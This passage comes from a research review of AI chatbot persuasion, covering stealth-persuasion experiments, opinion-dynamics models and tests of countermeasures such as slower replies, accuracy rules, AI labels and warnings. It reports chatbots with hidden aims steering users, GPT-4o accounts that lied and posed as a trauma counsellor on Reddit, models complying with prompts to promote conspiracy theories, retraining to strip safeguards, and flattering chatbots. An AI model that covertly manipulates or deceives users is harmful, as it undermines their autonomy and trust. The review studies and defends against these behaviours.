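The experiment made stealth persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked a subject on which people hold their opinions loosely, paid participants to keep talking and put economic topics in front of them. Other subjects would have given the chatbot far fewer chances to persuade. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections.

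A determined company could also do more than the researchers did. Their instruction was deliberately restrained, and they did not change the model itself, whereas a company could train one specifically to persuade. The company could also draw on slanted sources, or push users generally to the left or right instead of on one policy, which would give it chances to persuade in many more conversations. The researchers point out that such a campaign would also leave evidence in many more conversations, which outsiders could find by comparing the chatbot's answers to the same questions over time.

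Eight weeks may also be too short, because people who have used the same assistant for years may respond to it differently from new users.

### Five days of personal advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined how people's attitude to a chatbot changes as they keep using it. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day seeking advice about their relationships. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

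Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate in all three groups. After the first conversation, users of both personalised versions were less willing to take the advice than users of the non-personalised version, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, possibly because the chatbot seemed presumptuous. The gap then narrowed, mainly for the version with the questionnaire profile.

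By the end of the study, people whose chatbot had memory or no personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. The drop may matter more for steering beliefs than any single argument, because other people are a source of opposing views.

The study can't show that repeated use makes people easier to persuade. The chatbot gave advice and didn't argue for a chosen belief, and being willing to take advice about a quarrel with a sister is very different from being willing to change one's vote. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the change over five days could come from participants getting used to the daily questionnaire. The analysis also leaves out the roughly one in ten people who started but didn't finish, who may have been the least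 impressed by the chatbot.

### Is anybody being persuaded outside studies?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, someone would have seen the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. Foreign influence campaigns have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

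The election result is poor evidence about chatbots. Most voters who encountered AI in the campaign were watching an advertisement and could not argue back, and a four-point polling error has many possible causes. The result rules out only an effect large enough to outweigh all of those causes.

Tadepalli gives more direct evidence from a campaign that sent voters messages from an AI chatbot. Of the voters texted, 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations. On the generous assumption that everyone who replied was as persuadable as the participants in the overt basic-income chat, where the chatbot's side gained 21 percentage points, the campaign would win about 360 votes, or 0.4% of the people it texted. Persuasion may not even be the main purpose of these messages.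 CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using them to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

Reaching people also accounts for much of the cost. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is real but much smaller than one would expect, given that the AI conversations themselves cost almost nothing.

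Linch shares the doubts about real-world influence, and judges today's AI to be somewhere between an ordinary person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. But Linch also describes a case where AI did change minds outside a laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView with comments written by GPT-4o, and these accounts were more persuasive than 98% of human users. In OpenAI's own test, contractors had rated the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. However, people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the AI didn't have to win their attention first. The case fits Simon's view that attention is harder to get than agreement.

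Velez and colleagues note that even the small effect they found could matter in a close election. If a third of voters used a chatbot that raised its users' support for a ballot measure by 1 percentage point, the measure would gain a third of a point overall, which changes the margin by two-thirds of a point. Some contests are closer than that. But within the experiment's margin of error, the effect on the vote could be anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

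They also expect chatbots to have more opportunities for passing remarks as people bring more of their lives to them, and better training could make each remark more persuasive. Even with both changes, passing remarks would persuade much less than open argument. If the stealth chatbot had reached every user and had also gained the full 51% in persuasiveness that training produced in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments, its effect would have been about 0.10 standard deviations, less than a third of the overt conversation's.

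The sceptics' evidence mostly concerns outsiders trying to get into people's conversations. A company that runs a popular assistant already has people talking to it, and some of them raise politics themselves. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Velez and colleagues suspect that such users follow politics closely and are hard to sway. But these users start the kind of conversation that the stealth chatbot had to wait for, and neither the campaign figures nor the field experiment shows how far a slanted answer would move them.

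## Do the measured shifts fit the models?

The cycle-lane example used round numbers rather than measurements for the chatbot weight (0.1) and the anchor weight (0.2), but experiments now allow rough estimates of both. The chatbot weight w can be estimated from the share of the distance to the chatbot's position that people move immediately, and the anchor weight θ from how quickly that shift fades. Forecasting shifts in ordinary life also requires knowing how often people have persuasive conversations, which only field studies can measure.

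In the British follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months. Suppose that the average participant started at 40 and the chatbot argued for 100. One conversation then closed 12.9 of the 60 points between them, so w is 0.215 per conversation. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, the share that survived each month was

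(1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.83,

which makes θ about 0.17 per month.

Both values change if a round means one message instead of one conversation. If six messages each closed the same share of the remaining gap, the weight would need to be only 0.04, and the first message would produce less than a fifth of the total shift. Real first messages seem to do far more than a constant weight per message allows. In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a single tailored AI reply had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%.

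The anchor has a similar problem. With a θ of 0.2 per message, as in the cycle-lane example, half of a shift would disappear within about three silent rounds. If a round lasts a few minutes, almost nothing would remain by the evening, let alone ten months later. The Friedkin-Johnsen model uses the same θ to limit how far people move during a chat and to pull them back afterwards, but the two effects may therefore have different causes.

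### One shift fits several models

One rating before a conversation and one after it aren't enough to tell which rule a person follows, because each of the rules below turns 40 into 52.9. The rules differ only in their predictions for further conversations, which assume that those conversations follow immediately and that none of the shift fades in between.

| Rule | After a second conversation | After very many |
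|---|---|---|
| The same number of points every time | 65.8 | Off the scale |
| Averaging without an anchor, w = 0.215 | 63.0 | 100 |
| Averaging with an anchor of 0.2, w = 0.269 | 60.4 | 71 |
| Bayes' rule, with odds multiplied by 1.68 each time | 65.4 | Close to 100 |

(The last row treats the rating as a probability.)

Sometimes the rules are even algebraically the same. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated agents that keep a tally of evidence for and against a claim and gradually forget it. One step of their belief b is

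new b = b + η(e − b) + ρ(b0 − b),

where e is what the message supports and b0 is the first belief. This is a Friedkin-Johnsen step, with a move toward the message and a pull back to the start. The difference appears only over several steps, because η is the weight of the message divided by all the evidence the agent now holds, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Telling the rules apart therefore takes a series of ratings from the same person. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) points out that, outside small controlled experiments, researchers typically have only a few ratings per person. Some of those are just yes or no.

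### One conversation every month

The choice of rule matters a great deal once conversations repeat. Suppose that someone has a conversation like the British ones every month, and that 82.6% of any shift survives from one month to the next. If each conversation adds another 12.9 points, the total shift levels off at

12.9 / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points.

A person who started at 40 has only 60 points to go, so this rule takes them off the scale in the ninth month. If each conversation instead closes 21.5% of the remaining gap to 100, the shift levels off at

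12.9 / (1 − 0.785 × 0.826) ≈ 37 points.

The person then reaches 77 after each conversation and slips back to 70 before the next.

Both results depend on a steady curve fitted to only two measurements. If the effect instead fell to 1.9 points within a month and then levelled off, each conversation would shift the user's belief slightly but permanently, which is equivalent to a moving anchor.

| How shifts combine | How they fade | Total shift after 12 conversations | In the long run |
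|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of points | Steadily | 67 | 74 |
| Fixed share of the gap | Steadily | 37 | 37 |
| Fixed number of points | Quick drop, then a plateau | 34 | No limit |
| Fixed share of the gap | Quick drop, then a plateau | 27 | 60, the top of the scale |

A plateau gives a smaller shift than steady fading after a year, but a larger one in the long run. The measurement at ten months is also uncertain. If the true remaining shift was 0.4 points instead of 1.9, the two steady-fading limits fall to 44 and 29, and if it was 3.3 points, they rise to 101 and 41.

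Other experiments suggest faster fading. Over the first three weeks of the social-media pilot by Velez and colleagues, the effect shrank at a rate that would leave about 48% of it after a month. At that rate, if monthly conversations each had the British effect, the total shift would level off at 25 points under the adding rule and 21 under the gap rule. The choice of rule hardly matters when little of each shift remains by the next conversation.

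*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an even steeper fall. American Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after spending five minutes with a chatbot discussing how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of the effect had gone a week later, whereas only about 4% should have gone if 83% remains after a month. By contrast, in Teng and colleagues' Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements, the average index of persuasion rose from 0.087 to 0.158 in two weeks. Part of that rise also occurred after the harmless chats, and subtracting the index for those chats leaves a change from 0.107 to 0.128. These data are compatible with no fading over two weeks, so the same anchor weight can't describe all these beliefs.

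It is also unclear whether people who start further from the AI's position move more, as the gap rule predicts. In the British experiments, the AI's persuasive advantage over humans was larger among people who opposed the stance at the start. But when Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued openly against people's views on basic income, those with stronger views moved no further than others. They may have moved less, though this depended on the statistical method.

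In their eight-week field trial, users whose chatbot argued for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against it had 1.8. Such arguments reached users between one and two times a month, close to the schedule in the calculation, but they were passing remarks.

Under either rule, people who encounter more arguments should change their beliefs more. In the trial, extra remarks did not shift beliefs further, which supports neither rule, but the result was too imprecise to refute them. Giving the same people a second and third full conversation would be a much better test.

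### Students in discussion groups

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has a better experimental record than its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) cites the view that this is the only model of opinion change to have been tested on human subjects in a sustained series of experiments. Friedkin co-wrote the cited paper, but the tests do exist and the model fits their results well.

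In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) gave 30 groups of four students a series of 15 dilemmas. For each one, the students privately rated, from 0 to 100, how confident a person should be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. They talked until their opinions settled, usually for about 11 minutes, and wrote down a final answer. Each student then divided 100 units among themselves and the other members to show how much each person had affected their answer.

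The researchers used these weights in the model without adjusting anything to improve the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual final answers was 0.87, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.81. The second is the more demanding test, because final answers resemble initial ones whenever people move little. The model seemed to overstate the influence of initial answers slightly. When the researchers added the initial answer to a regression that already included the model's prediction, the initial answer received a weight of −0.28.

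*Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2019) used the same method with groups of three or four students who had to divide a resource, such as a state's tax revenue. Correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. Depending on the task, 85% to 92.5% of final answers fell between the group's lowest and highest initial figures. Averaging can't explain the answers that fell outside that range.

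Another task in the same study had a correct answer, which about a third of the students initially got wrong. Of the 30 groups, 27 reached agreement, all on the correct answer. A plain average of right and wrong answers would have fallen in between, so the students who were wrong must have given nearly all the weight to those who were right. The weights people give can therefore depend on the quality of the argument, whereas in the model they are fixed beforehand.

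The good fit is weakened as evidence because the students reported the weights after the discussion. Under the 2019 instructions, they were to keep all 100 "chips" if the conversation had no influence on them, and to give them all away if it made them abandon their approach. A student who knew that her answer hadn't changed would keep all her chips, and the model would then "predict" no change. Some of the correlation must come from students reporting the same change twice, in their answers and in their weights. Someone trying to steer beliefs would need to know the weights in advance. Past behaviour helps somewhat in predicting them, since students who had influenced their group more on earlier dilemmas tended to give themselves more weight on the next.

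The tests also rely on a link between the two weights. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* calls this the coupling condition, under which the anchor weight equals the weight that people give themselves. For one user and one chatbot, θ = 1 − w. The woman in the cycle-lane example, who gave the chatbot a weight of 0.1, would then have an anchor weight of 0.9 and settle at 31 instead of 50. Producing the British shift of 12.9 points from 40 would require a w of about 0.4 and a θ of about 0.6. The experiments support this coupled model, which has one number per person, but provide little evidence about versions in which θ and w vary freely.

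A student discussion also differs from a chat with a persuasive AI. The students were equals, any of them could give way, and the 2019 groups were told to seek agreement. A chatbot told to persuade holds its position and can supply dozens of factual claims. These experiments also didn't measure the students' opinions weeks later, so they can't confirm the slow drift back that the monthly θ comes from.

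Models of this family have done badly at forecasting public opinion. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) tested four models, two of them based on bounded confidence. They tuned the models on early rounds of the European Social Survey, then used each one to predict the next round from the one before. All four failed, and tuning had caused most of them to "freeze", meaning they just copied the previous round.

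The Friedkin-Johnsen model wasn't among the four, and each round of the survey has different respondents, so this doesn't test how one person responds to a chatbot. In the researchers' simulations, when opinions barely changed, a forecast of no change could beat even the model that had generated the data, because that model's randomness added errors. Small shifts, like those in the stealth trial, therefore give little information about the rule behind them.

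### Following a belief message by message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected a series of ratings from each participant, which most studies lack. Their platform, PersuasionTrace, asks participants to rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", after every message from the persuader. In the standard version, GPT-5 had four turns to argue against the side the participant leaned toward.

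The researchers sorted 84 of these sequences into two groups by shape. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in the first group ended up 0.039 from where they began, on average, and the 40 in the second ended up 0.437 away. The average across both is about 0.23, which describes neither group. The second group moved mostly early, then drifted partly back while the chatbot was still arguing.

Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with constant weights, a person who hears the same position in every message moves steadily toward the resting point and never turns back. The rule could reproduce the drift if the chatbot's weight fell during the conversation, perhaps because its best arguments come first or because people tire of it. A falling weight would fit the strong effect of a single message in *Just the Facts*. The evidence for two distinct types of people is weaker. The sorting method, k-means,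 splits any data into as many groups as the researcher requests, and Moore and colleagues say overall movement largely drove the split.

They also built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a map of connected beliefs in which a change to one alters the probability of others. For the social-media statement, one connected belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. Each turn has three steps:

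1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims and judges which beliefs each one supports or undermines, and how strongly.
2. The network raises or lowers those beliefs and recalculates the rest. The size of each push also depends on whether the simulated person responds more to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes the listener's reply from the updated beliefs.

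The network leaves out why the persuader chose these claims, so it is closer to the naive user in the sycophancy simulations than to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving the network 81 out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary language model playing the listener 65. The network's higher score than real people mainly shows that it looks plausible to another model. The researchers also compared each simulated listener's final beliefs and changes with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The network was hardly better than the ordinary model at matching real changes, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145. Predicting one real person from another gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues treat this comparison, which covered a single statement, as a pilot.

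The ordinary model and the network differed most clearly when the persuader merely repeated that the statement was true or false. Repetition shifted the ordinary model more than GPT-5's arguments did, but it shifted the network less. In one case, it raised the ordinary model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet from 0.03 to 0.92. A company that trained a persuasive chatbot on ordinary models might end up with one that repeats itself, which would not persuade people.

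### Can anyone predict how far a person will move?

When people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, it is hard to predict how much their beliefs will shift, even from a full transcript. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for practical advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial to the user. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing might get a chatbot that secretly promoted spending more money. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "investing more is generally beneficial even when the risk is high."

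The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance, but the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 20 to 22 points. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average shift for everybody would have done almost as well. Predicting no change for everybody would have been off by just under 16 points on average, compared with 14.3 for GPT-4o and 16.6 for Llama 3.1 70B.

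Adding each participant's demographic details and personality scores to the models' input hardly improved their predictions. GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. Tools for spotting manipulative language were worse predictors of how much a conversation changed beliefs. Shen and colleagues applied nine measures from earlier research, and only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the shift, at 0.14.

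These were 2024 and 2025 models with no special training for the task. Newer models, or models trained on thousands of real conversations, might get below 20 points, though the noise in people's own ratings limits how much they can improve.

Poor prediction limits how precisely a chatbot can move a belief to a chosen level. If its predictions missed by about 20 points, similar to the spread in the conspiracy experiment, only about one person in five would end up within 5 points of the target, even if the chatbot got the average right. To bring someone's belief to exactly 70, a chatbot needs an accurate measure of their current belief or an accurate prediction of how they will respond to the next message.

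A chatbot could make up for poor prediction by asking users for new ratings along the way and adjusting to them. If this reduced the spread of the final misses to 5 points, about two people in three would end up within 5 points of the target. But Moore and colleagues warn that repeated ratings may lead people to hold their answers steady, and a chatbot trying to steer users covertly would soon reveal its aim if it kept asking for their opinions on basic income. It would have to infer opinions from what users happen to say, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that such guesses are often far off.

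Many sponsors don't need this precision. A campaign that wants as much support as possible can push everyone in the same direction without knowing where anyone stands, and individual errors largely cancel out over a million users. Unpredictability is therefore a much weaker protection against shifting a population in one direction than against moving one person to an exact position.

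## Which limits on a chatbot's messages reduce its pull?

A company that wants its chatbot to sway people less can limit how much the chatbot writes, how fast it replies and what it may claim, and can also warn users. Researchers have tested all of these measures on real people, with results ranging from no detectable change in persuasion to a reduction of about two-thirds.

### Shorter and slower replies

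AI differs most from human persuaders in how much text it delivers and how fast. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In their second study, they held one version of the AI to the debaters' pace by using software to delay each reply by about 92 seconds and instructing the model to aim for a set length.

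The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already held, the next target was

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, if a model was supposed to average 51 words but had averaged 61 halfway through, its target for the rest would be 41. The final average was 55 words.

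Slowing the AI cut its words by four-fifths and its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, to about 70% of its usual level. It then tied with the debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points after practising for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

Participants were randomly assigned the fast or the slow AI, so the slowdown must have caused the loss, but it changed both length and delay, so it is unclear which mattered more. The number of claims probably played a part. In their 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned different prompts to their models, and prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The number of claims can't fully explain the result, though, since the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12.

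A word limit without the delay may reduce a chatbot's pull less. In *Just the Facts*, where GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories, one version had instructions to be as brief as possible. It wrote half as many words as the wordier version but made only a third fewer claims. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the brief version and 10.9 with the wordier one. That difference could be chance, but the results make it unlikely that brevity reduced the effect by more than about 1.5 points.

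Slower, shorter replies also have drawbacks for users. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, almost 12 points lower out of 100, and they rated their enjoyment of the conversation about 6 points lower. They were paid to wait, but someone who wanted a tax rule explained would probably give up after the second delay.

If a company slowed its chatbot only on contested subjects, a sponsor could still slip its arguments into replies about something else. The stealth remarks in Velez and colleagues' field trial were one or two sentences long, short enough to fit easily into 55 words.

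More conversations can also make up for weaker ones. In the earlier example, monthly conversations each close a fixed share of the gap, and their effect fades steadily in between. If each conversation is 30% weaker, the long-run shift falls only from 37 points to 30, because a smaller shift leaves a larger gap for the next conversation to close.

### One word can be enough

The slowdown worked because of how people respond to long lists of claims. It didn't work by making the messages too short to carry the necessary information, as a calculation shows. When a person's probability for a claim moves from p to q, the information she gains is

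q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) bits,

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Going from 50% to 99% takes 0.92 bits. Going all the way from 1% to 99% takes 6.5 bits, less than two letters drawn at random from the alphabet.

If a user believes that her chatbot is right 99 times in 100, a one-word "yes" can raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to 99%. Few people trust a stranger's chatbot that much on a contested policy, so it needs more words to argue its case. But people may well trust an assistant that much about a drug dose or a train time. Limiting how much text a chatbot can send therefore slows persuasion when users have little trust in it, but doesn't guarantee any protection when they trust it a lot.

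Persuasion theory leads to the same conclusion. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2026) study a sender who has only a fixed number of messages, like a loan officer who must reduce a thick file to one of a bank's credit grades. As with the prosecutor and the judge, the receiver knows the sender's strategy and reasons by Bayes' rule. The sender never benefits from having more messages than there are possible truths, or more than there are actions the receiver can take. For a yes-or-no question, two messages are enough for the best possible persuasion.

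When a belief is a single number, any set of beliefs that averages to the prior can be split into pairs that also average to the prior, so the sender loses nothing by using only the best pair. In the prosecutor's case, those were the beliefs produced by a flag and by a clearance.

Limiting the number of different messages a chatbot can send reduces its pull when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot can recommend any of ten books, each equally likely to suit a user best, and she buys a book only if she is at least 50% sure that it is the best one for her. By Aybas and Turkel's formulas, a chatbot with two possible messages can make a sale at most 20% of the time. This maximum rises to 40% with three messages, 60% with four and 100% with five. The last increase is larger because the chatbot no longer needs a message that leads to no sale.

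Aybas and Turkel also prove that adding one message to a menu of k raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its current value. Going from four messages to five in the bookshop example achieves that maximum. In ordinary language, however, even a 55-word limit leaves far more than five possible messages. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, extend the analysis to noisy channels and give the sender's best payoff in terms of the channel's capacity (the rate at which it can carry information), but a chat window has more capacity than the sender needs.

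### Keeping to the truth

An instruction to be accurate interferes with useful conversation much less than a delay does. In their third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues required GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was promoting or debunking a theory. When promoting theories, it raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when it was free to invent evidence. When debunking them, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 without the instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of its claims that were false when it promoted a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

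Much of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory. This happened in about 15% of the conversations in which it was instructed to promote one truthfully, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect. By these figures, roughly 4 of the 7 lost points came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model's failure to comply. The comparison is between two separately recruited groups, and the people in the third experiment were on average 11 years younger, but age made no reliable difference to how much people's beliefs changed.

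GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when it promoted them with accurate claims. This is expected from the vaccine model, which Chandra and colleagues used to show that a chatbot can mislead with selected facts. Even when GPT-4o had permission to lie, most of its claims for a conspiracy theory were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief rose by 11.5 points, about as much as in the rest. A fact-checker who judges claims one at a time can't catch this kind of persuasion, because each claim is accurate.

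The weakness is worse on policy questions. There are plenty of true things to say for and against a cycle lane, for example, so a chatbot can argue either side without breaking the rule. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can also leave the rule out.

Banning facts weakens a chatbot's persuasion, but it also removes the useful part of the conversation. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers told one version of GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. It used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead, and the debunking effect fell from 10.9 points to 3.8.

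### Refusals and corrections

A sponsor can remove a line from a prompt more easily than a behavior the model learned in training. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63% and refused outright in 16%. But a sponsor could have picked a different model. Gemini 3 Pro complied 88% of the time, Grok 4 94% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%.

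A sponsor with technical skill could also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o for their first experiment. The retraining proved unnecessary, since the version OpenAI had released promoted conspiracies just as readily.

Refusals make a chatbot less useful to honest users. A novelist may want a convincing speech for a character who believes the moon landing was faked, and a few conspiracy theories turn out to be true.

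Corrections work even after a chatbot has misled someone. In the second experiment, as in the first, they more than undid the chatbot's effect; belief in the second fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The corrector, a fresh copy of GPT-4o, had the whole transcript, including the persuader's hidden instructions. In the fourth experiment, people whom an AI had talked out of a theory kept their new doubts after a correction, so corrections don't just reverse whatever the previous chatbot achieved.

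If a company discovered that a customer had misused its model, it might correct its own users' beliefs in this way, though doing so would somewhat reduce their privacy. A sponsor running its own model has no reason to do this. If a chatbot selected only true facts, anyone correcting users' beliefs would also have to supply the facts it left out, since there would be no false claims to rebut.

### Telling users that it is an AI

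Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no AI label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one before and during the chat. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

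Labels also failed to make written messages less persuasive, and the source of a written message is harder to guess. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written case for one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and named no author to the rest. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and labeling made no significant difference, although almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

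Earlier studies had disagreed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive. But asking people how persuasive an argument is doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

Such labels don't harm useful conversation, and they may serve other purposes, such as helping people recognise fake accounts. But they reduce persuasion so little that a sponsor has no need to evade them.

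### Telling users what it wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a further group the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These told it which side to argue for, which method to use and not to reveal its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the others. As the theory of Bayesian persuasion would suggest, it helps to know how the chatbot picks its messages. People can learn a great deal about that from the instructions, but nothing from the words "AI-generated".

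A vaguer warning can also reduce a chatbot's pull. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned Americans before a chat that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 people, covering housing policy and 15 other political questions, the warning cut the change in views by an average of 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

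The warning almost certainly helped, but it is unclear by how much, and the 48% figure is less reliable than it looks. On average, the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved by 8.4 points, which would be a cut of only a quarter. However, the averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with a range from 0.5 to 16.3.

It didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether it also made people resist accurate information, and other experiments on this have had mixed results. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect on debunking, which still lowered belief by 9.1 points.

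*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which warning people about ChatGPT's political bias made it less effective at correcting their misconceptions. Each of the 2,144 American participants held an economic misconception, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, argued for the view of most academic economists. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and by 0.86 points, 28% less than without a warning, among those who also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

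People who had seen the photograph wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Any politician can issue a warning like this against a chatbot, whether or not the warning is justified. A sponsor could try to avoid the penalty by presenting its chatbot as sympathetic to the user's party.

A general note about AI bias had no effect in the same experiment, which seems to contradict Orchinik and Rand's result. The wording may explain the difference, since their warning mentioned motives and manipulation, while the general note said designers try to make the answers balanced.

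Training may protect people from AI persuasion without making them feel more suspicious. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes role-playing as a language model in training, and persuasive AI then influenced them less in several realistic scenarios. They rated their own knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but neither this rating nor their trust in AI explained the protection. Asking people how well they understand AI may therefore be a poor way to predict how easily it sways them. New users of an app may be unwilling to spend 15 minutes on such training.

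### Where warnings do little

Flattery seems harder to guard against than argument. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their lives. The chatbot treated their behaviour as reasonable. Some people saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw one that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The banners lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, respectively, but neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

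The data don't rule out a small benefit. The banners could have reduced people's sense of being in the right by up to 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth finding. All the participants had a sycophantic chatbot, so the study can't show what share of the chatbot's influence the banners removed. Still, people may find it easier to discount a stranger's case for a policy than to discount praise for something they did. The banners also made users less willing to come back, which gives companies a reason not to show them.

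Shoppers also ignored warnings in an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the titles in a book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. Afterwards they asked participants which titles the system had promoted and scored the share of their answers that were correct, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no promotion.

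| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

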